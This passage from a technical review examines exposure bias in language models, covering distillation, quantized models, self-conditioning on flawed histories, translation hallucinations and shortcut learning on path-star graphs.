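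4. The program joins the student's flawed steps, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction into one training example.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student on these examples. The prefixes are fixed, as in teacher forcing, but some contain the student's own mistakes followed by a recovery. The teacher never has to continue from the flawed steps.

With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, MOTAB solved 34.2% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, compared with 21.3% for fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. When Wang and colleagues left out the flawed steps and attached the correction directly to the last acceptable step, the score was 32.1%. Training on the student's mistakes thus accounts for about 2 of the 13 points. The other 11 came from changes that both versions share, including corrections that begin from the student's own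 acceptable text. The 2 points are uncertain, because the test has 30 problems with eight attempts each, so the difference is 5 attempts out of 240. Leaving out the flawed steps also lowered scores by about 2 points on AIME 2025 and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Wang and colleagues also compared MOTAB with on-policy distillation, using a smaller teacher and student.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
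|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

The two methods perform almost equally, differing by two or three attempts on AIME and one problem on MATH-500. On-policy distillation beat fine-tuning by 9 to 14 points, which could hardly have happened if the teacher's guidance on student-written text had degraded into what Wang and colleagues call "uninformative noise". In this experiment, reversed exposure bias at most made training less efficient. The on-policy method they chose comes from a paper about failures of on-policy distillation and ways to fix them, so a plainer version might have done worse.

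### Models compressed below three bits

The largest improvements that researchers attribute to reducing exposure bias come from compressed models. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced four small models from 16 bits per weight to an average of 2.79 or 1.88. Simple rounding left the models unable to solve maths or coding problems. Distillation from the uncompressed model on fixed text restored some of this ability. A second, on-policy stage, which used text the compressed model had generated, restored more. On average, the second stage raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 35% to 70% of the uncompressed level, and on the coding test HumanEval from 66% to 91%.

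Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits in detail. The figures in the table are for MATH-500.

| Model | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Ended in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 27.2% | 27% | 12% |
| Compressed, after distillation on fixed text | 10.4% | 95% | 70% |
| Compressed, after the on-policy stage | 24.2% | 53% | 17% |

They argue that quantization amplifies exposure bias because rounding slightly changes the probabilities at every step, which leads the model away from the prefixes it was trained on. They point out that the damage left after distillation on fixed text increased with answer length. Three of the models kept an average of 86% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where they generate no text. They kept 56% on GSM8K, where answers are about 130 tokens long, 27% on MATH-500, with about 410 tokens, and 16% on the competition problems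 of AMC23, with about 3,200.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can guess on multiple-choice questions. After simple rounding, the smallest model solved no maths problems but still scored 34.9% on multiple-choice questions, which is 76% of its uncompressed score. The longer tests are also harder, and accuracy would fall with length even without exposure bias. If compression added a 0.3% chance of a fatal error at every token, whatever the prefix, 68% of previously correct answers would still be correct after 130 tokens and 29% after 410, not far from the observed 56% and 27%. At that rate, almost none would still be correct after 3,200 tokens, so a constant error rate can't be the full explanation either.

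The on-policy stage also changed more than one thing. The student received a reward for each correct answer or working program, as well as the teacher's feedback. A response that loops until it runs out of tokens earns no reward, so the reward alone discourages loops. Chen and colleagues report that more distillation on fixed text, with the same data and number of steps, helped much less. This rules out extra training as the explanation, but not the reward. The smallest model scored 43.1% on GSM8K, higher than the 41.6% of its uncompressed version. Its teacher was a larger model, and the student evidently learned some mathematics as well as recovering what it had lost in compression.

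The benefit also depended on the model. Falcon3-1B, from a different family, improved from 16.0% to 19.2% on MATH-500 at 2.79 bits but did not improve on either coding test. Where the stage helped, it needed little text. The maths phase used at most 4,480 responses, from 140 steps of 32 responses each.

### A cheaper gain from teacher-written text

On-policy distillation takes a lot of compute and memory because the student has to generate new text at every step, one token at a time, and the teacher has to stay in memory to score it. The two models also normally need the same vocabulary. Teacher-generated text, by contrast, can be reused for many training passes and many students. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to improve the student without using any of its own text.

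They compared two kinds of target, both on teacher-written prefixes. A hard label is the single token that the teacher chose, and a soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities. They also combined the two:

loss = λ × (soft-label loss) + (1 − λ) × (hard-label loss)

The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests for two pairs of models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Labels | Qwen2.5, 7 to 3 | Llama, 8 to 1 |
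|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 52.5% | 16.4% |
| Soft only | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| Fixed mixture | 53.6% | 24.2% |
| Best adaptive mixture | 55.2% | 26.3% |

The advantage of mixing soft and hard labels is puzzling, because soft labels already contain all the information in hard labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, training on either would lead to the same result. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured the average divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, KL[τ‖q], after the teacher's prefixes and after the student's own. They define exposure bias as the second average minus the first. Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but more closely on the student's own, so the measured exposure bias fell.

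They explain this by distinguishing between "bridges" and "gardens". At a bridge, the next token must be exact, as with a plus or minus sign in a calculation. In a garden, several tokens are acceptable, such as "great" or "excellent" in a conversation. To tell them apart in theory, they imagine forcing one particular token after a prefix, letting the teacher write the rest, and measuring how much this increases the disagreement between student and teacher. If many tokens would cause a large increase, the prefix is a bridge. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on one token, which helps at bridges, while soft labels preserve the variety that gardens allow.

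In practice, Wang and colleagues use simpler signals. One version sets λ to 1 minus the probability of the teacher's most likely token, so hard labels dominate where that probability is high. Reversing this rule reduced accuracy, as their explanation predicts.

The result may have less to do with recovery than the definition suggests. Hard labels made the student's probabilities more concentrated, so it would pick fewer unlikely tokens and its prefixes would stay closer to the teacher's. The measured exposure bias would then fall even if the student handled a bad prefix no better. This would fit Huszár's diagnosis that models trained by maximum likelihood put too much probability on bad text. But uniformly sharper probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because changing the temperature, which concentrates or spreads the probabilities at every step, did not consistently match the mixture.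 The measurement also depends on the teacher being reliable after student-written text, which the argument about reversed exposure bias contradicts.

For the Qwen2.5 pair, the fixed mixture beat on-policy distillation by an average of 1.43%, and each training step was 9.7 times faster. On-policy distillation did far better against fine-tuning in the MOTAB comparison, but that comparison used competition mathematics, where solutions are long, and its fine-tuned student learned only from hard labels. The tests here included many multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for errors to accumulate. The two approaches can be combined, since mixed labels also improved on-policy distillation when Wang and colleagues applied them to prefixes written by the student.

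## Tests on trained models: replacing correct prefixes with flawed ones

Because comparisons between training methods seldom isolate exposure bias, researchers have also tested trained models by changing only the text the model continues. They give the model a gold prefix, a prefix it wrote itself, or a deliberately corrupted gold prefix, and compare the continuations. If training on gold prefixes has made the model sensitive to flaws in the prefix, it should do worse after its own text than after gold text of the same length. If errors also accumulate, the gap should widen as the prefix grows.

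Deliberately damaging a prefix shows how a model would behave if the prefix contained many errors, but not how often the model produces such a prefix itself. For example, a model may continue scrambled text badly even though it would never write such text.

### Wikipedia prefixes and the model's own

Tianxing He and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer and a smaller recurrent network on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing. Each trial began with 20 tokens of a real article. The next 20 to 60 tokens either came from the same article or were randomly sampled from the model, and the model then generated another 20.

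They began by reading samples with prefixes of 100 tokens or more, and noticed no difference in quality between continuations of real text and of the model's text. The transformer wrote fairly good sentences even after they shuffled the words of a real prefix. In an article about an air force officer named Headlam, it described a wing commander who "replaced Headlam in October 1942".

To quantify the effect, they defined two ratios, both of which exceed 1 if the model does better after gold prefixes:

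text ratio = score of the text after gold prefixes / score of the text after the model's own prefixes

prediction ratio = prediction error after the model's own prefixes / prediction error after gold prefixes

The score in the text ratio is a standard measure such as BLEU, with thousands of real passages as references. Prediction error is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones, which are unknown for human text. He and colleagues therefore used the 16-layer transformer to generate a new training set and trained a 4-layer transformer on it, so that the larger model's probabilities are the true ones for the smaller model. The distance in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a fixed maximum.

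| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 40-token prefix | 60-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (BLEU), own prefix | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Text (BLEU), shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Prediction, own prefix | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Prediction, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

The model did at most a few percent worse when continuing its own prefixes than when continuing gold ones, and the gap did not grow with prefix length. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale of 0 to 5, they scored continuations of gold prefixes 0.02 to 0.04 points higher on quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher on consistency with the prefix, again with no clear trend across lengths.

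The BLEU figures are less reassuring than they look because BLEU doesn't check whether the text fits the prefix. Even shuffling the whole prefix lowered the score by only 6% to 10%. The prediction ratio is more sensitive, but the small transformer was weak, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text compared with 24 for the large one. Its errors were probably large after gold prefixes too, which makes any additional error look small as a ratio.

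He and colleagues also let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before they measured anything. The damage shrank as the model wrote more. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps the effects of exposure bias from building up. The published version of their paper is titled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The experiments show that the text goes back to looking normal, but none of the measures checks facts. A translation that goes wrong at "We lost" could recover in this sense and still be false.

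A small ratio also doesn't mean that a model produces good text. A model that sampled words by frequency alone, regardless of the prefix, would get a perfect score. ScratchGAN, an adversarially trained model that never used teacher forcing, mostly predicted better after its own prefixes than after gold ones, but its developers acknowledged that teacher-forced models produced better text.

### Accumulated error over 512 tokens

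Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for an ideal model. They measured the error at each token as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tested model's probabilities from the stand-in's.

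Let ε be the average error per token on gold prefixes up to length l, and let R be the total error over the same length when the model reads its own text. Then:

accumulated error = R / ε

excess error = (R − l × ε) / (l × ε)

If the model predicts as well after its own text as after correct prefixes, R is l × ε, so the accumulated error equals l and the excess is zero. The table shows the excess for six decoding methods and a measure of how often the text repeats four-token sequences. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

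| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 0.16 |
| Top-k sampling (k = 100) | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Top-p sampling (p = 0.94) | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 69.7% | 0.81 |

Arora and colleagues report that the accumulated error grew "near-quadratically" with length, and they suggest that this causes the repetitive and incoherent text that GPT-2 writes under greedy and beam search. They also warn that perplexity on held-out text would not reveal the problem, because it correlated almost perfectly with the error on gold prefixes (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token on prefixes the model generated (0.40).

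Their figures imply that the accumulated error grows faster than linearly with the length l, but much more slowly than l², the worst case in the imitation-learning bound. The accumulated error is l × (1 + excess), and they found that the excess rises roughly in a straight line. If greedy decoding reaches an excess of 61% at 512 tokens, it has about 30.5% at 256, so the accumulated error rises from 334 to 824. That is a factor of 2.5, compared with 2 under linear growth and 4 under quadratic growth. A figure caption in the paper gives an excess of over 70% for greedy decoding, which hardly changes the factor.

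### Where the two studies really disagree

Both teams divide the error after the model's own text by the error after gold text, so their results are easier to compare than their conclusions suggest. The 39% excess that Arora and colleagues found for plain sampling corresponds to a ratio of 1.39, averaged over the text, while He and colleagues found prediction ratios of about 1.01 to 1.03. Both figures come from plain sampling, so the decoding method can't explain the difference. Arora and colleagues also report larger figures for greedy and beam search, which He and colleagues did not test.

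Prefix length explains a good part of the gap between the two results. If the average excess under plain sampling rises in a straight line to 39% at 512 tokens, the excess at a single position rises twice as fast, to about 3% at 20 tokens, 9% at 60 and 15% at 100. Prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens are too short to show most of what Arora and colleagues measured. But He and colleagues should still have seen the ratio climb to around 1.09 at 60 tokens, and it stayed near 1.01.

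The choice of distance can explain some of the rest. Suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next after either prefix, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after a gold prefix and 0.99 and 0.01 after its own. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Arora and colleagues' measure uses, more than triples, from 0.51 to 1.61, because it heavily penalises an overconfident model that almost rules out a plausible token. He and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which nearly doubles, and the total variation distance, which rises by less than a quarter.

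The measured error also depends on which model stands in for the ideal one. He and colleagues used the model that had generated the training data, so its probabilities were correct after any prefix. Arora and colleagues used another network trained on gold text, which may itself predict poorly after a strange prefix. The GPT-2 they tested had apparently not been fine-tuned in the same way as this stand-in, so part of the measured error may reflect the difference between Wikipedia and the web text GPT-2 learned from.

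The order of the decoding methods also casts doubt on whether mistakes in the prefix cause the excess error. If they did, a higher temperature should increase the excess, because it makes the model pick more unlikely tokens, but it gave the lowest excess of all. Ranking the methods by excess error gives almost the same order as ranking them by repetition, with only greedy and beam search swapped. Arora and colleagues propose that some randomness keeps the model from drifting into contexts that lead to bad text. The measure may also mainly reflect how differently two networks behave once a text starts to loop. Repeating He and colleagues' design, with its exact source, at 512 tokens and with several decoding methods would settle much of this.

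### Exposure bias as a failure to generalise

This disagreement depends heavily on the measure, which supports Schmidt's argument that exposure bias is a failure to generalise by some unstated standard other than likelihood. Held-out likelihood penalises a model for any probability it assigns to text outside the test set. Probability assigned to a good new sentence lowers the score as much as the same probability assigned to an ungrammatical one, so likelihood can't show which kind the model tends to write. In Schmidt's view, remedies that alter the training prefixes are forms of regularisation. He recommended studying exposure bias in text generated without an input.

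If this is right, a model's own prefixes should do little harm as long as it generalises well to them. He and colleagues add that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce a model that does much worse on its own prefixes. In their example, half of all sequences start with A and half with B, but a model starts with A 90% of the time. If its next prediction is off by 0.4 after A and exact after B, its average error is 0.2 on gold prefixes and 0.36 on its own, a ratio of 1.8. But the model's accuracy after B suggests that B was common in the training data, in which case it should also have learned to start with B more often.

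The example only covers prefixes that occur in the data. After a prefix that doesn't, such as "We lost", the model depends entirely on generalisation. Larger models usually generalise better, so Schmidt's argument suggests that they should also handle their own mistakes better. This is easier to test on a task with one right answer at each step than on open-ended text.

### Running sums with false totals

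In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave chat models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user named one word, and the model added that word's number to a running total and replied with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any error was a failure to carry out simple steps.

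Suppose "apple" is 12, "chair" is −5 and "house" is 30, so the correct running totals are 12, 7 and 37. Turn accuracy, the main measure here, counts only new mistakes. A model that answers 12, 9 and 39 makes one error, because on the third turn it correctly added 30 to its previous total of 9.

The team first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, half the runs would have been free of errors for about 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but accuracy per turn declined in all of them as the conversation went on.

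A longer conversation contains more text and more of the model's mistakes, and either could cause the decline. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

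Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but size did not stop errors in the history from reducing their accuracy. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as it filled with errors. This is some evidence against the idea that self-conditioning is simply poor generalisation.

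As with He and colleagues' shuffled prefixes, the results show how sensitive the models are to errors, not how much errors reduce their performance in ordinary use. A model that is right 99% of the time would on average have one wrong answer in its history at turn 100. The effect becomes serious for a model that errs more often, because each error makes the next one more likely.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published records of AI agents failing at multi-step tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates from reading other people's annotations. An agent may also repeat an action because it fails to find a better one, regardless of its history.

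### Thinking, checking and a shorter memory

Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a likely continuation, and the history contains only earlier answers, not the reasoning behind them, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The researchers also noticed that the models did not refer back to previous answers in their reasoning. The models may therefore have ignored the flawed prefix instead of learning to cope with it. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

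In a test that did not use flawed prefixes, thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its thinking counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Other remedies worked less well or only under special conditions:

- When the instructions told them to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context with checks and then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
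- Gemma3-12B did much better when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This works because the task needs only the latest total. Since a shorter history contains both less text and fewer errors, the result doesn't show which of the two was responsible.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped the same model only slightly.

Thinking does not protect models from every kind of flawed text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On 13 of the harder problems from AIME 2025, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 88% to 82%. Accuracy still dropped on most tests when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle where the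 goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts also resembled the structure of the wrong solution.

Those solutions mostly came from other models and were part of the input, so this is not exposure bias in the strict sense. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions. A wrong solution to the current problem is probably harder to ignore than a list of old totals.

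### Inherited errors and new ones

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separates the parts of such a task. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time with thinking mode off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the code if it had appeared before. Its previous answers stayed in its context.

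In 20 runs, the model never lost count, and it made copying and adding errors on about 0.4% to 0.5% of the relevant steps throughout. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. To test whether self-conditioning was responsible, Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind. The rate still rose, from about 0.1% to more than 1%, so earlier errors can't be the whole explanation, although this check used only five late errors on each of two computers. Repeats after 150 or 300 steps can only occur late in a run, and the model also mistakenly flagged more new codes as the list grew.

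Serval then changed one of the model's own counts, around step 100, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high up to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, the runs without a reminder contain only one error, because the model correctly added one each time. A wrong value can therefore persist without any self-conditioning, and correcting it takes outside information.

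Irrelevant text before each record also made the model lose count within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. A correct reminder before every message prevented this completely, while neutral text of the same length did not. With a single reminder after the first error, only 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 went wrong again. All these results come from one model family and one very simple counter, which the model was instructed to carry forward.

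Models recover more often when they can work out the right answer from the question itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test that takes correct step-by-step solutions, changes one step, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and ended with a wrong answer in 28%. These shares depend on a language model's judgement of the outputs. A simpler rule-based count put the share of errors that carried through at 43%.

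### Two explanations of self-conditioning

According to the usual account of exposure bias, models do poorly after flawed prefixes because they lack practice at continuing after a mistake. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested artificial practice by inserting errors into worked solutions and training models to notice and correct them. The models did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and when they did catch one of their own errors, they often repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between artificial errors and the model's own. The usual account could still be right if practice must involve a model's own mistakes, as on-policy training does.

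Alternatively, the model may have correctly learned that mistakes in text tend to occur together. Someone who gets one sum wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. Sinha and colleagues lean towards this view. They compare self-conditioning to a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, an ability that improves with model size.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed how such an inference can be right for a reader and wrong for a writer. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert correctly concludes that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is:

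1. It has seen the expert open each box equally often, so it picks one at random.
2. It reads its own choice as it would read the expert's, as evidence of where the prize is.
3. It therefore expects the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

In their notation, the model computes P(prize | a), where a is the box it opened, when it should compute P(prize | do(a)). The "do" marks the choice as the model's own action, which is not evidence of where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. The mistake disappears if the model's input includes the prize's location, because the choice then adds no information about it. It also matters less when the rest of the context makes the hidden fact clear.

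For self-conditioning, the hidden fact would be how reliable the writer is. Suppose careful writers, who get 1% of steps wrong, produce 90% of texts, and careless writers, who get 30% wrong, produce the rest. The chance that the first step is wrong is 3.9%. After one error, there is a 77% chance that the writer is careless, so the chance that the next step is also wrong rises to 23%. After two errors in a row, it is 30%. A model that treated its own slip as an action, rather than as evidence about the writer, would keep predicting a 3.9% chance of error.

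The model that goes from 3.9% to 23% behaves correctly by the standard of likelihood. If it has learned these frequencies exactly, its samples match the data, and a tenth of them will contain as many errors as a careless writer's work. Like any exact model, it has no exposure bias as He and colleagues or Arora and colleagues measure it. Its behaviour is a fault only because users want a careful writer every time, which is the kind of unstated standard Schmidt had in mind. More training on the same text would not change this behaviour.

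### An experiment that would separate them

Sinha and colleagues varied the errors in the history but not those in the training text, so their results fit either explanation. A better test would be to train small models from scratch, by teacher forcing, on running sums with controlled errors, then insert wrong totals into the history and measure the accuracy of the next turn.

| Errors in the training text | If the model lacks practice | If the model infers a careless writer |
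|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy falls | No reason to fall, since no writer was careless |
| Spread evenly over all texts | Little change | Little change |
| Concentrated in some texts | Little change | Accuracy falls as far as it does in those texts |

The two explanations make opposite predictions for the rows with no errors and with concentrated errors. Accuracy might also fall in both rows, which would mean both explanations are partly right.

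Developers of large chat models can't easily repeat the training, but they could test how a model interprets the errors. They could show it the same wrong totals with a note that a faulty program had randomly altered some of its answers. The errors would then no longer be evidence of a careless writer, so a model that had inferred one should recover much of its accuracy, while a model that lacks practice should do no better. Cheng and colleagues' warnings come close to this test, and they didn't restore accuracy, which counts somewhat against the inference explanation. However, a warning that a solution is wrong gives the model no evidence that its own work is reliable, and the structural resemblance suggests that models also simply copy what is in front of them.

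## Reliance on correct prefixes: shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A model can also fail when its prefix is correct but its input is unlike anything in its training data. Some researchers attribute part of this fragility to training on correct prefixes. They suspect that when the earlier tokens predict the next one well enough, the model takes a shortcut and learns little from the input, as in the 2015 speech experiment. Such a model looks accurate as long as it receives correct prefixes, but it is weak at predicting tokens that only the input can determine.

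### Medical translators outside medicine

Wang and Sennrich looked for this shortcut in machine translation. They trained transformers to translate German medical text into English, then tested them on more medical text and on four unfamiliar kinds: IT documents, laws, the Koran and subtitles. They also trained systems to translate German into Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland, using 100,000 pairs of legal sentences, then tested them on blogs.

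They compared teacher forcing with minimum risk training, which takes a teacher-forced model and trains it further on its own translations:

1. For each German sentence, the model samples four translations.
2. The training program gives each one a loss of 1 minus its BLEU score against the reference.
3. It rescales the model's probabilities for the four translations so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights in an average:

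   risk = sum over the four translations of (weight × loss)

4. The optimiser adjusts the parameters to lower this risk.

Suppose four translations of "Wir haben ihn gefunden." carry equal weight and have losses of 0 ("We found him."), 0.5 ("We lost him."), 0.6 ("We have found it.") and 0.9 ("Do not pass it."). The risk is their average loss, 0.5. Training favours the first translation, whose loss is below this average, and discourages the last two, whose losses are above it. Like MIXER, the method scores finished outputs instead of setting a target for each token.

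The table shows BLEU scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Test text | Teacher forcing | After minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical (familiar) | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Four other fields | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Legal, into Romansh (familiar) | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Blogs, into Romansh | 18.0 | 18.7 |

In these two setups, the method helped only on unfamiliar text, as the shortcut explanation predicts. This pattern is not universal, because the method also gained 0.5 points on a separate German-to-English benchmark where the training and test text came from the same field.

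### How many hallucinations remained

Wang and Sennrich counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the German sentence. Two native speakers of German rated fluency and adequacy separately. They agreed on adequacy in 82% of cases and on fluency in 66%.

On medical text, the teacher-forced systems hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of translations. On the other four fields, the share was 33%, and minimum risk training reduced it to 26%. For systems trained without label smoothing, a common technique that discourages overconfident predictions, the share fell from 35% to 29%. Both reductions, measured on 500 translations per system, were statistically significant, but they removed only about a fifth of the hallucinations. Overall quality on unfamiliar text also barely improved. BLEU rose by 0.8 points to 12.0, more than 46 points below the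 score on medical text, though scores from different test sets are not strictly comparable.

Minimum risk training changes the loss as well as the prefixes, so the shortcut may not account for the whole fifth of hallucinations that disappeared. The count can also fall because a translation becomes less fluent. For a line from the Koran about not listening to "Ableugner" (deniers), the teacher-forced system wrote "Do not drive or use machines." The retrained system wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which is no better as a translation but does reproduce part of the German word. Some of the remaining hallucinations may also come from reliance on the prefix, since training with four samples per sentence need not remove it completely.

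### Probabilities along a translation

More direct evidence comes from the probabilities that the systems gave to fixed texts. Wang and Sennrich paired each German sentence with its reference translation and with a distractor, a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set, and averaged the token probabilities at each position. The teacher-forced system gave clearly higher probabilities to the reference only at the first few positions. After that, it gave the distractor's tokens about the same probability. For example, "machines" is a likely next word after "Do not drive or use", whatever the German sentence means.

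A small preference at each position would make a large difference over a whole sentence. Suppose the reference's first token is four times as probable as the distractor's, and all later tokens have a probability of 0.5 in both. The reference is then four times as probable overall, however long the sentences are. If the distractor's later tokens had a probability of 0.4 instead, the reference would be 37 times as probable after ten more tokens. Minimum risk training moved the system toward the second case by widening the gap between reference and distractor at later positions.

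The comparison is flawed because the distractors were medical sentences and the references were not. A system trained on medicine should find medical phrases easier to continue, even if it makes full use of the source. However, Wang and Sennrich report similar trends when the references were medical too. On medical input, though, the system preferred the reference's first few tokens much more strongly, so hallucinations rarely started. This would explain why reliance on the prefix does little harm on familiar text.

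It would also explain why a more thorough search made the results worse. When beam search keeps more partial translations at each step, an unlikely opening has a better chance of surviving until its later tokens, which are easy to predict, raise its rank. The table shows results for the four unfamiliar fields.

| Partial translations kept | Hallucinations, teacher forcing | Hallucinations, minimum risk | BLEU, teacher forcing | BLEU, minimum risk |
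|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 33% | 26% | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 9.4 | 10.9 |

With greedy decoding, which keeps only a single partial translation, the 3-point difference is 6 of the 200 sentences rated per system and could easily be due to chance.

### A graph with five arms

The medical systems did well on familiar inputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which a similar shortcut makes a model fail even on inputs like those it was trained on. A path-star graph consists of a central node with several arms of equal length. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. The node numbers are random and change from graph to graph. An example with five arms is:

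- 10 → 4 → 31 → 8 → 57
- 10 → 22 → 6 → 90 → 13
- 10 → 75 → 18 → 2 → 44
- 10 → 63 → 39 → 71 → 5
- 10 → 17 → 86 → 50 → 29

If the goal is 44, the answer is 10, 75, 18, 2, 44. The easy way to find it is to start at 44 and trace the connections back to the centre. Teacher forcing makes most of this work unnecessary:

| Gold prefix | Target | Connections leading on | Chance of being right without using the goal |
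|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 5 | 20% |
| 10, 75 | 18 | 1 | 100% |
| 10, 75, 18 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 10, 75, 18, 2 | 44 | 1 | 100% |

From the second row on, the model only has to find the one connection that starts at the last node of the prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that uses the shortcut and guesses the first node predicts 80% of next tokens correctly, but only 20% of complete paths.

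In use, such a model might choose 22 and then continue without error through 6, 90 and 13. To confirm that trained models behave this way, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node. On graphs with five arms, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end in at least 99.5% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

The fault arises in training and doesn't depend on errors accumulating in use. The model's only wrong decision is its choice of the first node, which follows a prefix that is the same in training and in use. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed even paths of length 40 almost without error. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) links the failure to learn the first node to exposure bias and warns of cascading errors, but errors don't cascade in this task.

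Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that checking and retrying cannot repair such a model. That is too strong for this task, because a program could easily check whether a path ends at the goal. If the model made a fresh random guess each time, the program would need five attempts on average to find a correct path. But the program would be doing the search, and the model would still not have learned to plan.

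### Why the first choice stays at chance

Predicting the later nodes could have taught the model to trace the path backwards. Finding 2 from the goal takes one lookup, finding 18 takes two, and finding 75 takes three. But once the model can predict 18 and 2 from the prefix, their loss is close to zero and it learns nothing more from them. Only the loss on 75 remains, and getting just one or two of the three lookups right doesn't reduce it, because any wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one of 1,000 combinations would beat guessing, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer this as an intuition and acknowledge exceptions. For example, a model already inclined to repeat the same operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

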